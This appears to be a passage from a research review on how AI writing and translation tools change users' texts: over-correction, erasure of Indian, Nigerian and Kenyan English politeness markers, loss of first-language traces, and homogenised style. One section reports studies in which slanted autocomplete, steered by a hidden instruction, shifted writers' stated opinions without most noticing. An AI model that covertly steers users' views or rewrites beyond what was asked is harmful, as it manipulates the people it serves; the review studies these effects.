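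More elaborate instructions eased this trade-off. Karpo and Chernodub added eight worked examples and a list of 25 types of error, which brought Claude's results to 41 matching edits and about 21 others. They also found that models edited less when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when it received one per request and 50.5% when it received 120. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the model's attention is spread more thinly, but they didn't test this. On a separate test, Gemini's precision was 53% with the plain request and 82% with 15 sentences per request and an instruction refined over many trials, which few people who want help with a cover letter will write.

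Asking a model to avoid needless changes doesn't always help. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a test in which a model received this instruction along with an over-corrected version and a cautious version of each sentence, and its overall performance got worse.

Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice also has a limited effect. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed all 13 measured features of style in the same direction, whether they were asked to improve a story or just rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the changes 32% smaller but left their direction the same. This did more to limit the flourishes that the models added than to prevent the loss of contractions and first-person pronouns.

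The rewritten stories also contained fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract language. This is closer to a change in framing, because a narrator's reasons for acting can reveal what they value. But the experiment didn't include a request to correct only the grammar, so we can't tell from it how much these models would change under that instruction.

Software can also filter edits after a model has made them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct the same sentence several times and keeps only the edits that appear in most versions. This reduced over-correction and made the results depend less on the prompt's wording. It should help against accidents such as the swapped comparison in the student's essay. It would do much less against value drift, because an edit that reflects a habit of the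 model will probably appear in most versions and be kept.

None of these experiments tested whether showing writers each change reduces the shift. The light users in the money experiment saw the model's advice before acting on it, and their essays resembled the control group's, but they had chosen to use the model this way. Writers can also pick up the model's wording from its advice. One light user asked for comments on a draft and copied the suggested phrase "it is important to recognise that" into the essay.

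Marking each change helps most when the changes are few and separate. The learners' essays averaged 193 words, so gpt-4o-mini's grammar corrections differed from the experts' versions by about 50 words per essay and its rewrites by about 105. A writer can check a dozen marked edits one by one, but has to compare a paraphrased paragraph with the original as a whole. Even a single marked edit may be hard to judge. The student who wrote about perks and cons would probably have noticed that the comparison was the wrong way round, but a writer who believes that "salient" means something like "promising" would see no problem.

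## What polishing removes from regional Englishes and first-language traces

Polishing removes many expressions typical of Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English. Some of these expressions convey respect for the reader, so removing them could change the values in a text. Polishing also hides the clues that software can use to guess a writer's first language. Losing these clues, such as a missing "the", usually doesn't change the text's values.

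### Rank and respect in "kindly do the needful"

A regional English is an established variety with its own vocabulary and rules, so its conventions are not learners' mistakes. According to Purdue OWL's *World Englishes*, the linguist Braj Kachru showed that Indian English is a variety of its own, distinct from British and American English. Many people who write it grew up with another language and so count as non-native writers, but much of what looks odd to an American editor is normal in Delhi. For example, "do the needful", meaning "do what is necessary", is archaic in North America but current in India, according to a contributor quoted in Language Hat's *Do the Needful*.

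Valentine's *Politeness Models in Indian English* analyses conversations from India and argues that speakers carry the politeness of Indian languages over into English. That politeness depends on where two people stand in relation to each other, whereas the usual American and European kind treats them as equals and values clarity. In one conversation, a student who disagrees with a professor keeps calling her "ma'am", and the professor answers "my dear", which the student could hardly say back.

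This helps to explain "kindly do the needful". A British writer would often soften a request by making it a question. Valentine explains that a command can be very polite in Indian languages because the verb usually has an ending that honours the listener. English verbs have no such ending, so "kindly" can show that respect instead. "The needful" also leaves the reader to decide what is necessary, which suits a style of politeness that avoids telling a superior what to do.

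But "kindly" does not always express deference. Buregeya and Otiso (2025), in *Kindly as a polite request mitigator and more in Kenyan English usage*, collected 105 emails and phone messages, many of them from students to their lecturers. A Kenyan student who writes "Kindly get back to me as soon as possible" is being respectful. Yet the Collins dictionary, which they quote, says that asking someone to "kindly" do something shows authority over them or anger. A British lecturer might therefore take offence, and a model that changed "kindly" to "please" would convey the student's respect better than the original. In other messages the word adds almost nothing, as in "I will not be able to attend the meeting kindly". Degenhardt (2021), in *Requests in Indian and Sri Lankan English*, notes that research on requests in South Asian Englishes is scarce, so it is uncertain how often an Indian "kindly"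 conveys rank.

### Counting the expressions that disappear

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, counted how many regional expressions survive when a model edits a text. They listed 108 "markers" of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English in three categories: vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to move to an earlier time); politeness, such as "respected sir" or the Singaporean particle "lah"; and syntax, such as "discuss about". Their 1,490 texts were emails, social media posts and news articles, 539 of them in American English for comparison. Some of the emails came from the Enron and Hillary Clinton archives. Navneet and colleagues don't explain how they decided which variety of English each text belonged to.

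Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters edited every text three times. The first prompt asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, and the second for better clarity and grammar. The third repeated the second and added "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". Software then searched the outputs for the markers and calculated

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

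The email "Kindly do the needful and revert back" contains three markers ("revert back" means "reply"). If a model returns "Please take the necessary action and revert back", one marker remains, and the erasure rate is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. If it returns "I would be most grateful for your help and your reply", the rate is 1, although the email is at least as deferential as before. The rate measures the loss of particular expressions, so it is only a rough guide to the loss of respect.

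The table shows what the five models did with the first prompt, which asked for a professional text.

| Type of marker | Instances in the texts | Chances to erase (five models) | Erased | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 198 | 990 | 708 | 71.5% |
| Syntax | 166 | 830 | 467 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | 260 | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1% |
| All | 624 | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that politeness would suffer most, because a model can drop a polite formula without changing the content of a message. That makes sense, since a model that drops "prepone" still has to say that the meeting is now earlier. But they don't break the counts down by expression, so if most of the 198 politeness markers were "kindly", the 71.5% figure mainly describes what happens to that one word.

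### Did the models erase a tenth of the markers or half?

Navneet and colleagues' main result is an erasure rate of 10.26% across all prompts. They report a rate of 11.56% for the first prompt, but their table shows that the models erased 53.1% of the markers with that prompt. An average over texts can differ from a share of all markers, but a nearly fivefold difference needs an explanation.

The likely explanation is that the paper's average includes texts that had no markers to lose. The paper states that every text contained at least one marker and that the rate was calculated only for texts with markers. But 624 markers are too few for each of the 1,490 texts to have one, or even each of the 951 texts that weren't American. The statistical tests also use 7,450 results per prompt, which is 1,490 texts times five models, so texts without markers must have counted as texts that lost nothing.

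This could reconcile the two figures. If the texts with markers lost 53.1% of them on average and all the others scored zero, an overall average of 11.56% would require about 22% of the texts (0.1156/0.531) to have had markers. That is roughly 324 texts with about two markers each, which is plausible. For an Indian manager's email full of Indian expressions, the better estimate is that about half of them would be removed.

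There are smaller discrepancies too. The rates for the three prompts average 9.70%, not 10.26%, and the rates for the five models with the first prompt average 12.2%, not 11.56%. None of this changes the ranking of the categories, but the decimals are not very reliable.

### Asking a model to keep the regional voice

The erasure rate fell from 11.56% when the models were asked for a professional text to 8.21% when they were asked to preserve regional expressions, a reduction of 29%. Including texts without markers lowers both rates in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the 29% figure. If the models erased 53% of the markers in the first case, they would still have erased about 38% in the second.

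The 29% also overstates the effect of asking for preservation, because the first prompt asked for a professional text and the third did not. The second prompt, which asked only for clarity and grammar, already lowered the rate to 9.34%. Adding the words about cultural voice lowered it by a further 12%. In this experiment, leaving out the request for a professional text did more to keep "kindly" in the text than asking for cultural preservation did.

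Some of the gain may be superficial. Navneet and colleagues use "false preservation" for cases where an expression is still there but has lost its social meaning. For Mistral-7B, one of the five models, the share of these cases rose from 8% to 23% with the preservation prompt. Their example has "kindly" in both versions, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell that its meaning was lost without asking people who use the word. No speakers of the three varieties judged the outputs. Forcing the models to copy marked expressions as they wrote cut the erasure rate by 47% in a trial with 200 texts.

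Navneet and colleagues conclude that a model can keep regional expressions without losing meaning. They measured meaning preservation as the cosine similarity between the original and the output. Their comparison of prompts supports this conclusion, since similarity rose slightly as erasure fell, but their comparison of models does not. Across the five models, those that erased more with the first prompt had higher similarity, from Qwen3-8B (3.5% erasure, 0.589 similarity) to Mistral-7B (20.5% erasure, 0.857 similarity).

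Perhaps Qwen3 kept more markers because its training included more varieties of English, as Navneet and colleagues suggest. But it may also have added comments to its output. If it wrote "I replaced 'kindly' with 'please'", for example, the software would count "kindly" as preserved, and the comment would lower the similarity. Navneet and colleagues don't report checking for this. They also tested no commercial models, so the popular assistants could do better or worse.

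### Guessing a writer's first language

A list of markers covers only expressions that someone thought to include. Native language identification, the task of predicting a writer's first language from text in another language, can also use differences that nobody listed. Japanese and Spanish speakers tend to make different mistakes in English and to prefer different phrasings, and a classifier can use both. If the classifier is less accurate after an edit, the edit has removed something that distinguished the groups.

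Uluslu and colleagues used this to compare edits of their 450 learner essays, 50 for each of nine first languages. They hid names, places and nationalities, then asked two models to identify each writer's first language, choosing from the nine or "other". Picking one of the nine at random would be right 11% of the time.

| Version of the essay | GPT-4o correct | Qwen3.6-Plus correct |
|---|---|---|
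| Learner's draft | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Minimal corrections by experts | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Minimal corrections by a specially trained system | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Grammar correction by gpt-4o-mini | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| Rewrite by gpt-4o-mini | 28.7% | 25.3% |

After experts fixed the clear errors, GPT-4o got only 17 fewer of the 450 essays right, so it had relied mostly on phrasing that a careful human corrector leaves alone. Gpt-4o-mini removed much more of this phrasing, even though its prompt, "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors", is one that many learners might type.

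The wrong guesses are weak evidence of what the rewritten essays sound like, because GPT-4o often defaulted to Spanish when unsure and Qwen3.6-Plus tended to default to Chinese. GPT-4o's default probably inflates its 48% accuracy on rewritten essays by Spanish speakers. Its accuracy on the other rewritten essays was 46% for Hindi speakers, 40% for Chinese speakers, and about 21% on average for the remaining six languages.

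### First-language traces in published abstracts

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for the same loss in published work. They trained two open models to recognize eight groups of authors (American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean), then tested the models on computational linguistics abstracts, 50 per group for each of three periods. They inferred the authors' first languages from names and affiliations.

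The classifier based on Qwen3 was 72.8% accurate on abstracts from before 2016, 65.0% on those from 2016 to 2022 and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. The one based on Gemma 3 was 71.8%, 62.8% and 59.0% accurate over the same periods. Only the first drop is statistically significant, and it came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano link it to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016, but acknowledge that shifts in research topics and broader exposure to multilingual media could also have contributed.

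The small second drop doesn't rule out an effect from language models. When Utami and Sasano had three models rewrite the abstracts from 2016 to 2022, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. If models had rewritten one in five recent abstracts this way, overall accuracy would have fallen by about four points, too little to detect reliably with 400 abstracts per period.

The abstracts that Utami and Sasano studied seem to have become more alike, but it isn't clear that they became more American. The researchers suspect that writing tools push everyone towards American English, partly because their classifiers increasingly mistook British abstracts for American ones. But the Qwen3 classifier's precision and recall imply that it labelled 85 of the 400 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as American and 106 as Korean. After GPT-4o had rewritten them, the numbers were roughly 97 and 168.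 The rewriting presumably didn't make the abstracts more like the work of Korean linguists. More likely, "Korean" had become the classifier's label for a style that many authors now share, much as GPT-4o defaulted to "Spanish" when uncertain. In the latest period, the French, German and Italian authors also used articles much less often than before, moving towards the lower rates previously associated with East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a shift towards a neutral style that language models tend to produce, not towards native English.

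Not all groups lost their first-language traces. Between the first period and the last, the share of abstracts that the Qwen3 classifier recognized fell from 72% to 30% for Japanese authors, but only from 92% to 86% for Chinese authors. Utami and Sasano wonder whether Chinese authors use Chinese models that edit differently, but they have no data on which tools anyone used.

### When a lost trace affects values

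Using "the" less often does not change a European author's views. Edits can make an author's first language harder to guess by removing an unusual preposition or by removing part of the author's worldview, and the drop in accuracy alone does not show which was removed.

In one essay by a Hindi speaker, correcting "most of learners searches online method" removes a clue to the writer's first language without changing the thought. But the learner also wrote that English is crucial "to live well in this world". GPT-4o-mini kept this phrase when it corrected the grammar. When it rewrote the essay, however, it called English essential for "navigating the world effectively". Living well is a broader and more moral aim than being effective. The learner also began two sentences with "As we know", which presents a claim as shared knowledge, and the rewrite kept only one. Uluslu and colleagues suggest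 that the phrase may reflect South Asian teaching or habits of discourse. They chose these sentences to explain why GPT-4o stopped identifying the writer's first language as Hindi, and nobody has counted how often such changes occur.

Lost politeness bears more directly on values. "Respected sir" places the reader above the writer. If a model regularly replaced it with "Hello" in Indian writers' emails when they had only wanted their grammar checked, it would shift those emails from hierarchy towards equality, which would count as value drift. Navneet and colleagues come close to showing this, but their figure of 71.5% comes from the prompt for a professional text. In many offices "professional" means informal and direct, so a model that writes "Hello" may be doing what the writer asked. The prompt that asked only for clarity and grammar would be the better test, but they don't break down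 its results by type of marker.

Human readers could judge whether editing changes how deferential an email seems, which a count of markers cannot show. Indian readers could rate the deference in an email before and after editing, without knowing which version is which. British or American readers could rate the same pairs, since the recipient of an email from Mumbai may well be in London. The two groups might disagree about whether "kindly" made the email more respectful.

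## What writers accept, undo and come to believe

In most of the experiments on polishing and regional English, nobody checked the model's version before the researchers measured it. Writers can undo a model's changes, so a shift in values reaches readers only if writers leave it in. When people write with a model, they keep much of its wording. They tend to fix the problems they notice, such as a wrong fact or a missing religious phrase. If the model's text favors one side of an issue, some of them come to agree with that side. But none of the experiments described here scored values or stance in texts by people known to be non-native writers.

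### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All had spent their whole lives in one country. Each wrote at least 50 words of English on four topics: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with autocomplete from GPT-4o, and the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without it.

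The topics follow Geert Hofstede's picture of culture as an onion, with visible layers such as food, heroes and rituals around a core of values. The email was meant to bring out those values.

Whenever a writer with autocomplete paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o offered up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. Writers ignored or rejected nearly 88% of the suggestions but accepted about six per essay, enough to fill much of a short text. On average, 53% of the characters in the Indians' finished essays came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% in the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues call this share reliance, and it excludes suggested words that the writer later deleted.

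Indian participants finished 35% faster with autocomplete and American participants 30% faster. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the Indians had to work harder for this benefit, partly because they modified suggestions in more of their essays (63.5% compared with 59.4%). They call this difference highly significant, but their test treated 100 random resamples of the same essays as if each were new data. With 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

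### Whose style moved

To see whether the two groups' writing became more alike, Agarwal and colleagues compared the embedding of every Indian essay with that of every American essay on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when everyone wrote alone and 0.54 when everyone had autocomplete. Part of this rise is unrelated to the writers' countries, because any two essays will share some of GPT-4o's phrasing if it writes about half of each.

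Giving autocomplete to only one group is a better test of direction. The table shows how much similarity rose in each comparison as an effect size (*d*), the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Essays compared | Who had autocomplete | Rise in similarity (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian with American | Both groups | 0.44 |
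| Indian with American | Indians only | 0.22 |
| Indian with American | Americans only | 0.12 |
| Indian with Indian | All writers | 0.26 |
| American with American | All writers | 0.33 |

Autocomplete brought the Indians' essays closer to the Americans' natural writing than it brought the Americans' essays to the Indians'. One would expect this if GPT-4o writes more like an American than an Indian, but the Indians also used more of its text. If the effect grows in proportion to reliance, Americans who relied on GPT-4o as much as the Indians did would have shown an effect of about 0.15 (0.12 × 0.53/0.42) instead of 0.12. Greater reliance might therefore explain about a third of the difference.

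Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier use is itself a cultural difference and that removing it from the analysis would hide the harm. Their reply is fair if the question is what happens to Indian writing, but it is less helpful for judging how American GPT-4o's style is.

Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays. Every Indian participant who wrote alone contributed four essays, and each essay appears in 29 pairs, so one person with unusual habits affects 116 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent doesn't bias the averages, but it makes the reported p-values far too small. A sounder test would account for how much the result depends on which people took part. The difference between 0.22 and 0.12 might not be statistically significant under such a test, and the paper doesn't report any test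 of that difference.

They also trained a classifier to guess from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without autocomplete and 83.5% of the time for essays written with it. On just the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because Indians wrote 36 of the 65 emails with autocomplete.

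The email result is the most convincing in the study. Each person wrote only one email, and even if each email counts as a single observation, the fall is nearly three times its standard error (roughly, how much such a difference varies by chance). However, the result doesn't show whether one group's writing moved toward the other's. The phrases GPT-4o suggested most often for the emails included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". If both groups accept these, their emails become harder to tell apart without either group sounding more like the other.

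Grammar corrections alone are unlikely to explain the convergence between the Indians' and Americans' essays. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker on all the essays, with its spelling rules turned off because it mistook Indian names for errors. With autocomplete, errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans. The Indians who wrote alone also repeated words more than the Americans did, and this difference disappeared with autocomplete.

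### Diwali, biryani and Shah Rukh Khan

Agarwal and colleagues also read the Indian participants' essays for cultural detail. One participant, who wrote without autocomplete, described Diwali as an occasion to worship the goddess Laxmi with family, and mentioned earthen lamps and the worship of cows. Another, who had autocomplete, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and called it a time of "happiness and warmth". This would be a change in framing, from a religious occasion to an enjoyable one, if the same person had written both essays.

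But two different people wrote these essays, and the researchers chose which essays to print. They say that details such as firecrackers were missing from the essays written with autocomplete, yet the autocomplete essay they print about Diwali mentions fireworks and diyas (small oil lamps). Another essay written with autocomplete, about the new year festival of Ugadi, describes offering a special dish to the writer's deities and asking for their blessing. It is more devout than the unassisted essay printed beside it.

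The biryani essays have the same problem. The participant who wrote alone makes it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eats it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The one who used autocomplete praises its "rich flavors and spices", which sounds written for tourists. Agarwal and colleagues call this a Western gaze, meaning that Indians describe their own food as an outsider would. But the second participant also mentions Hyderabadi biryani, a regional variety that an outsider might not know.

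GPT-4o had less influence on what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and Christmas for a festival. No Indian who wrote alone chose sushi, while three of the 36 with autocomplete did. Three of the 24 who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 with autocomplete, which is nearly the same share.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without autocomplete to 44% with it. This appears to be a counting error. According to their list of names, 23 of the 36 participants with autocomplete chose an Indian, which is 64%. They seem to have counted each of the 16 different Indian names once, which gives 44%, although five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam. The share therefore rose, and although the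 sample is too small for the rise to mean much, the result isn't evidence that autocomplete replaced Indian heroes with Western ones.

The logs also show that participants resisted some suggestions. GPT-4o's first suggestions were almost all Western celebrities, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first one suggested. People evidently knew whom they admired and kept typing until GPT-4o suggested that person. They were less particular about the phrases around the name, so a change of framing could go unnoticed there.

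Agarwal and colleagues did not score the essays for values or stance. Participants completed a short survey of their own values after writing, but the researchers used it only to confirm that the groups were culturally different. The Indians and Americans differed on eight of its ten values, including tradition and conformity. The researchers read the essays on food, festivals and public figures for cultural content. They analysed the emails only with software, although the email was the task meant to bring out values. It remains unknown whether autocomplete changed how deferentially the Indians addressed their bosses or which reasons for leave they thought worth giving.

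The Indian participants were also unusual. They used Prolific, which operates entirely in English, and 85% of them had a bachelor's or master's degree. Agarwal and colleagues note that they may know American culture better than most Indians do, which could have led the study to underestimate the effect.

### Making a model's draft sound like its user

In post-editing, unlike autocomplete, the model writes a draft first and the person revises it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can do this when their personal style matters to them. Their 81 participants, also from Prolific, each picked six writing tasks from a list that included wedding vows, eulogies and apology letters. They did two alone. For the other four, they supplied some invented details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound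 like themselves.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. In the tasks where participants cared most about style, editing a model's draft raised its similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to other model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The gap between the two similarities shrank by about 40%, from 0.22 to 0.13, but the edited texts still resembled the model's writing more than the participants' own.

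Participants may not have been able to close the whole gap, because they wrote alone on different tasks from the ones they edited, and a person's writing varies between tasks, such as an apology and wedding vows, even without a model. But the edited texts were also more similar to one another than the texts people wrote alone were, which suggests that some of the model's style remained in all of them.

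The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. The heavy users in the essay experiment on money and happiness, by contrast, felt a loss of voice. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer post-editing for this kind of writing in future.

Some edits restored content related to values. Participants added explicitly religious language to eulogies and condolence letters, and one took wording from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Others changed American spellings to British ones or replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". One participant found "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" too flowery and changed it to "an amazing man".

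Writers also looked for signs of AI, mostly the well-known ones. They removed 23% of the long dashes in the drafts and used five times as many contractions. They nearly always kept words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were much more common in the drafts than in people's own writing.

One set of wedding vows shows how selectively writers can correct a draft. The draft promised a home filled with "laughter, honesty, and curiosity", and the participant changed "curiosity" to "love". They also replaced a compliment on their partner's "quick wit" with one on their partner's love. These edits made small corrections to what the text valued, but the participant kept the draft's promises, including the one to "always choose love over pride". Some of the promises may have come from details the participant had supplied, or the participant may have liked them. It is also possible that the participant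 would never have thought of promising this but found nothing wrong with it once it was on the page.

We can't tell from these examples how often people restore a value that a draft left out. Baumler and colleagues read about a fifth of the edited texts closely and prioritized those where editing had worked well. A religious participant who left a secular eulogy unchanged would probably not have been in that sample.

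Baumler and colleagues had also planned to test whether people from marginalized groups need to edit more to express their identity. They compared 10 white participants with 23 Hispanic or non-white participants who wanted their race or ethnicity to come across. The drafts started out closer to the white participants' own writing according to one style model, but further from it according to another. They conclude that the groups were too small and the style models not sensitive enough to settle the question.

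Their results may also be too optimistic for non-native writers. Baumler and colleagues recruited only people fluent in English, reasoning that others may have a less clear sense of their personal style in the language. This makes sense for a study of style, but it excludes people who may find it hardest to repair a draft. Someone can know what they believe about the dead but not know that "passed on to a better place" and "is no longer with us" commit them to different beliefs.

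### When the assistant takes a side

A writer can undo a change of stance only if they still hold the original view. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change the writer's opinion as well as the text. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a social media post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

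At first, GPT-3 continued the participants' arguments when they strongly disagreed with its assigned view. The researchers therefore inserted a hidden instruction before each participant's last sentence, telling GPT-3 to continue with its assigned side. An ordinary assistant without such an instruction might have just helped people say what they already thought.

Other people then judged whether each sentence presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. Participants who wrote with GPT-3 were about twice as likely to argue for the side its suggestions favoured as people who wrote alone (*d* = 0.5). The effect was larger among those who finished in under 160 seconds, so some participants probably accepted suggestions to save time. But it was still *d* = 0.34 among those who spent four to six minutes writing at least five sentences. Most participants also did much of the writing themselves,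 accepting none of GPT-3's words in 63% of their sentences.

After writing, participants answered a survey on whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media. The effect on survey answers was *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and *d* = 0.19 for the critical one. Opinions changed less than half as much as the texts did, and participants seem to have accepted much of the changed wording without coming to believe it.

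Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about 14% thought the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that participants changed their answers to please the researchers.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest several explanations. The assistant may have supplied new arguments, but its influence should then have grown as people wrote, and the shift was already present in the first sentence. People may also infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences praising social media concludes that they like it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the control group saw no arguments from GPT-3.

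A larger study did include such a comparison. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, in which attitudes moved towards the assistant's position both in the writing and in a later survey. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than the same kind of arguments written out in advance, and that they influenced people of all political leanings.

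Biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news aggregator's summary that doesn't specify the comparison group. The summary also reports that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. This is evidence against the idea that people are persuaded only by what they write themselves. It also means that the assistant can influence a text even when the writer accepts none of its suggestions.

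Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after they wrote and that "nothing helped". Jakesch and colleagues had not tested warnings. A general warning may fail because it doesn't identify which sentence is slanted, and most people in these experiments couldn't see the slant themselves.

### Weaker leanings and non-native writers

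These experiments show that a slanted assistant can change opinions, but not that ordinary assistants do. Of the whole sentences GPT-3 suggested in the 2023 experiment, 86% supported its assigned side and at most 6% supported the other, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. If a commercial model supported one side in 60% of its suggestions and the other in 40%, the difference would be 20 points. If influence is proportional to this difference, the effect on opinions would fall from about 0.2 to about 0.05.

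An effect that small would be hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That means 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and 6,400 for an effect of 0.05. Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 per group. But their participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while many people use one every day. It is unknown whether small effects add up or wear off between uses, because participants were surveyed shortly after writing.

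Many models are neutral by default on political issues. An assistant like this might make people less certain of their views without changing the average opinion.

Neither study of opinions reports results for non-native writers. Jakesch and colleagues recorded age, gender, politics and education but not first language, and the abstract of the larger study mentions no comparison by language. The effect on non-native writers could be larger or smaller than on native writers. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research by Buschek and others in which non-native speakers used suggestions more than native speakers did, which would expose them to more of the model's arguments. But someone who accepts a suggestion for help with English may pay less attention to its opinion than someone who accepts it for its argument.

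If the tool does change writers' opinions, it becomes harder to judge whether an edit helped. A writer who compares two versions may approve the new one because the tool has already changed their mind. Researchers would need to know what the writer thought beforehand, but Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask, since people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to defend it. They asked participants afterwards to recall their earlier opinions, but the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking a week or two before the writing task, among many unrelated questions, would probably work better.

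## How translation by a model can shift a text's stance

By default, language models mostly translate faithfully, and none of the studies described here shows them moving non-native writers' texts towards one political or moral view. But a model's translation can soften a contested word, hide who is responsible or leave out content its developer doesn't allow. Researchers have looked for such changes in United Nations speeches, politically sensitive Hebrew texts and tweets about depression. They mostly measured word choice, translation quality or emotional tone, and none used drafts by ordinary writers who needed them in English.

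### Where a translation can change an evaluation

Translators often have to choose between expressions that describe the same thing but judge it differently. The table gives invented examples.

| Part of the text | One English version | Another English version | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested noun | The militants attacked at dawn. | The terrorists attacked at dawn. | Whether the writer condemns the attackers |
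| Modal verb | Schools must consult parents. | Schools should consult parents. | How binding the duty is |
| Pronoun | We have to protect our rivers. | The country has to protect its rivers. | Whether the reader shares the duty |
| Agent | The ministry closed the school. | The school closed. | Who is responsible |
| Word of certainty | The reform has presumably failed. | The reform has failed. | How sure the writer is |
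| Culture-bound term | She showed filial piety. | She was good to her parents. | Whether her care was a duty or a kindness |
| Omission or refusal | The judge, a coward, resigned. | The judge resigned. | Whether the criticism reaches the reader |

Even an accurate translation of a culture-bound term can confuse readers. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) quotes the sentence "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE", which means little to someone who doesn't know that a Berliner is a doughnut and the ICE is a train. Translators sometimes replace such references with familiar ones. This does the writer no harm with a word like "Berliner", but it can remove the value that a sentence was about if the replaced term is "filial piety".

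Machine translation may be especially likely to change words that express certainty. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) report in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* that both human and machine translation bring a text's emotional vocabulary closer to what is usual in the target language. Only machine translation also narrows the text's range of meanings, particularly among words about knowledge and belief.

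As with polishing, such changes count as drift only if they go in the same direction for many writers. Random translation errors can make some opinion pieces more favourable to a policy and others less. Poor translations can also garble sentences without favouring either side. These problems can hurt an individual writer as much as drift does.

### From translation programs to general language models

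Older translation programs only translated. Statistical systems assembled a translation from short phrases, which kept them close to the source, according to the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*. (GDELT uses machine translation to monitor online news in 65 languages.) The neural systems that replaced them, such as DeepL, process a sentence as a whole. Sharkey explains that an encoder represents each source word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and a decoder then picks the words of the translation one by one according to their probability. Developers train these systems on millions of sentences paired with human translations. The results read more fluently, which can make mistakes harder to notice.

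ChatGPT and DeepSeek differ in part from dedicated translation systems, although Sharkey treats them as the same kind of translator. General language models learn mainly from text that isn't paired with a translation, and they translate because a user asks them to. They can therefore adjust the tone on request, ask a question, add a comment or decline, which a dedicated system can't do. According to the GDELT Project's *Generative AI*, they also handle slang and new expressions better than neural translation systems, which tend to be too formal and literal.

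This flexibility also allows a model to add content. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) describes translations involving an Indigenous Andean language that were otherwise faithful but mentioned traditional medicine or chicha, a local drink, when the source did not. More fluent translations in that study tended to be less accurate, so a writer who can judge only how natural a translation sounds might choose the less accurate one.

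Sharkey distinguishes two sources of ideology in machine translation. "Mass ideology" comes from the training texts and reflects the habits of the many people who wrote or translated them. "Elite ideology" comes from developers, who restrict what a model may produce, partly under pressure from governments, investors and the media.

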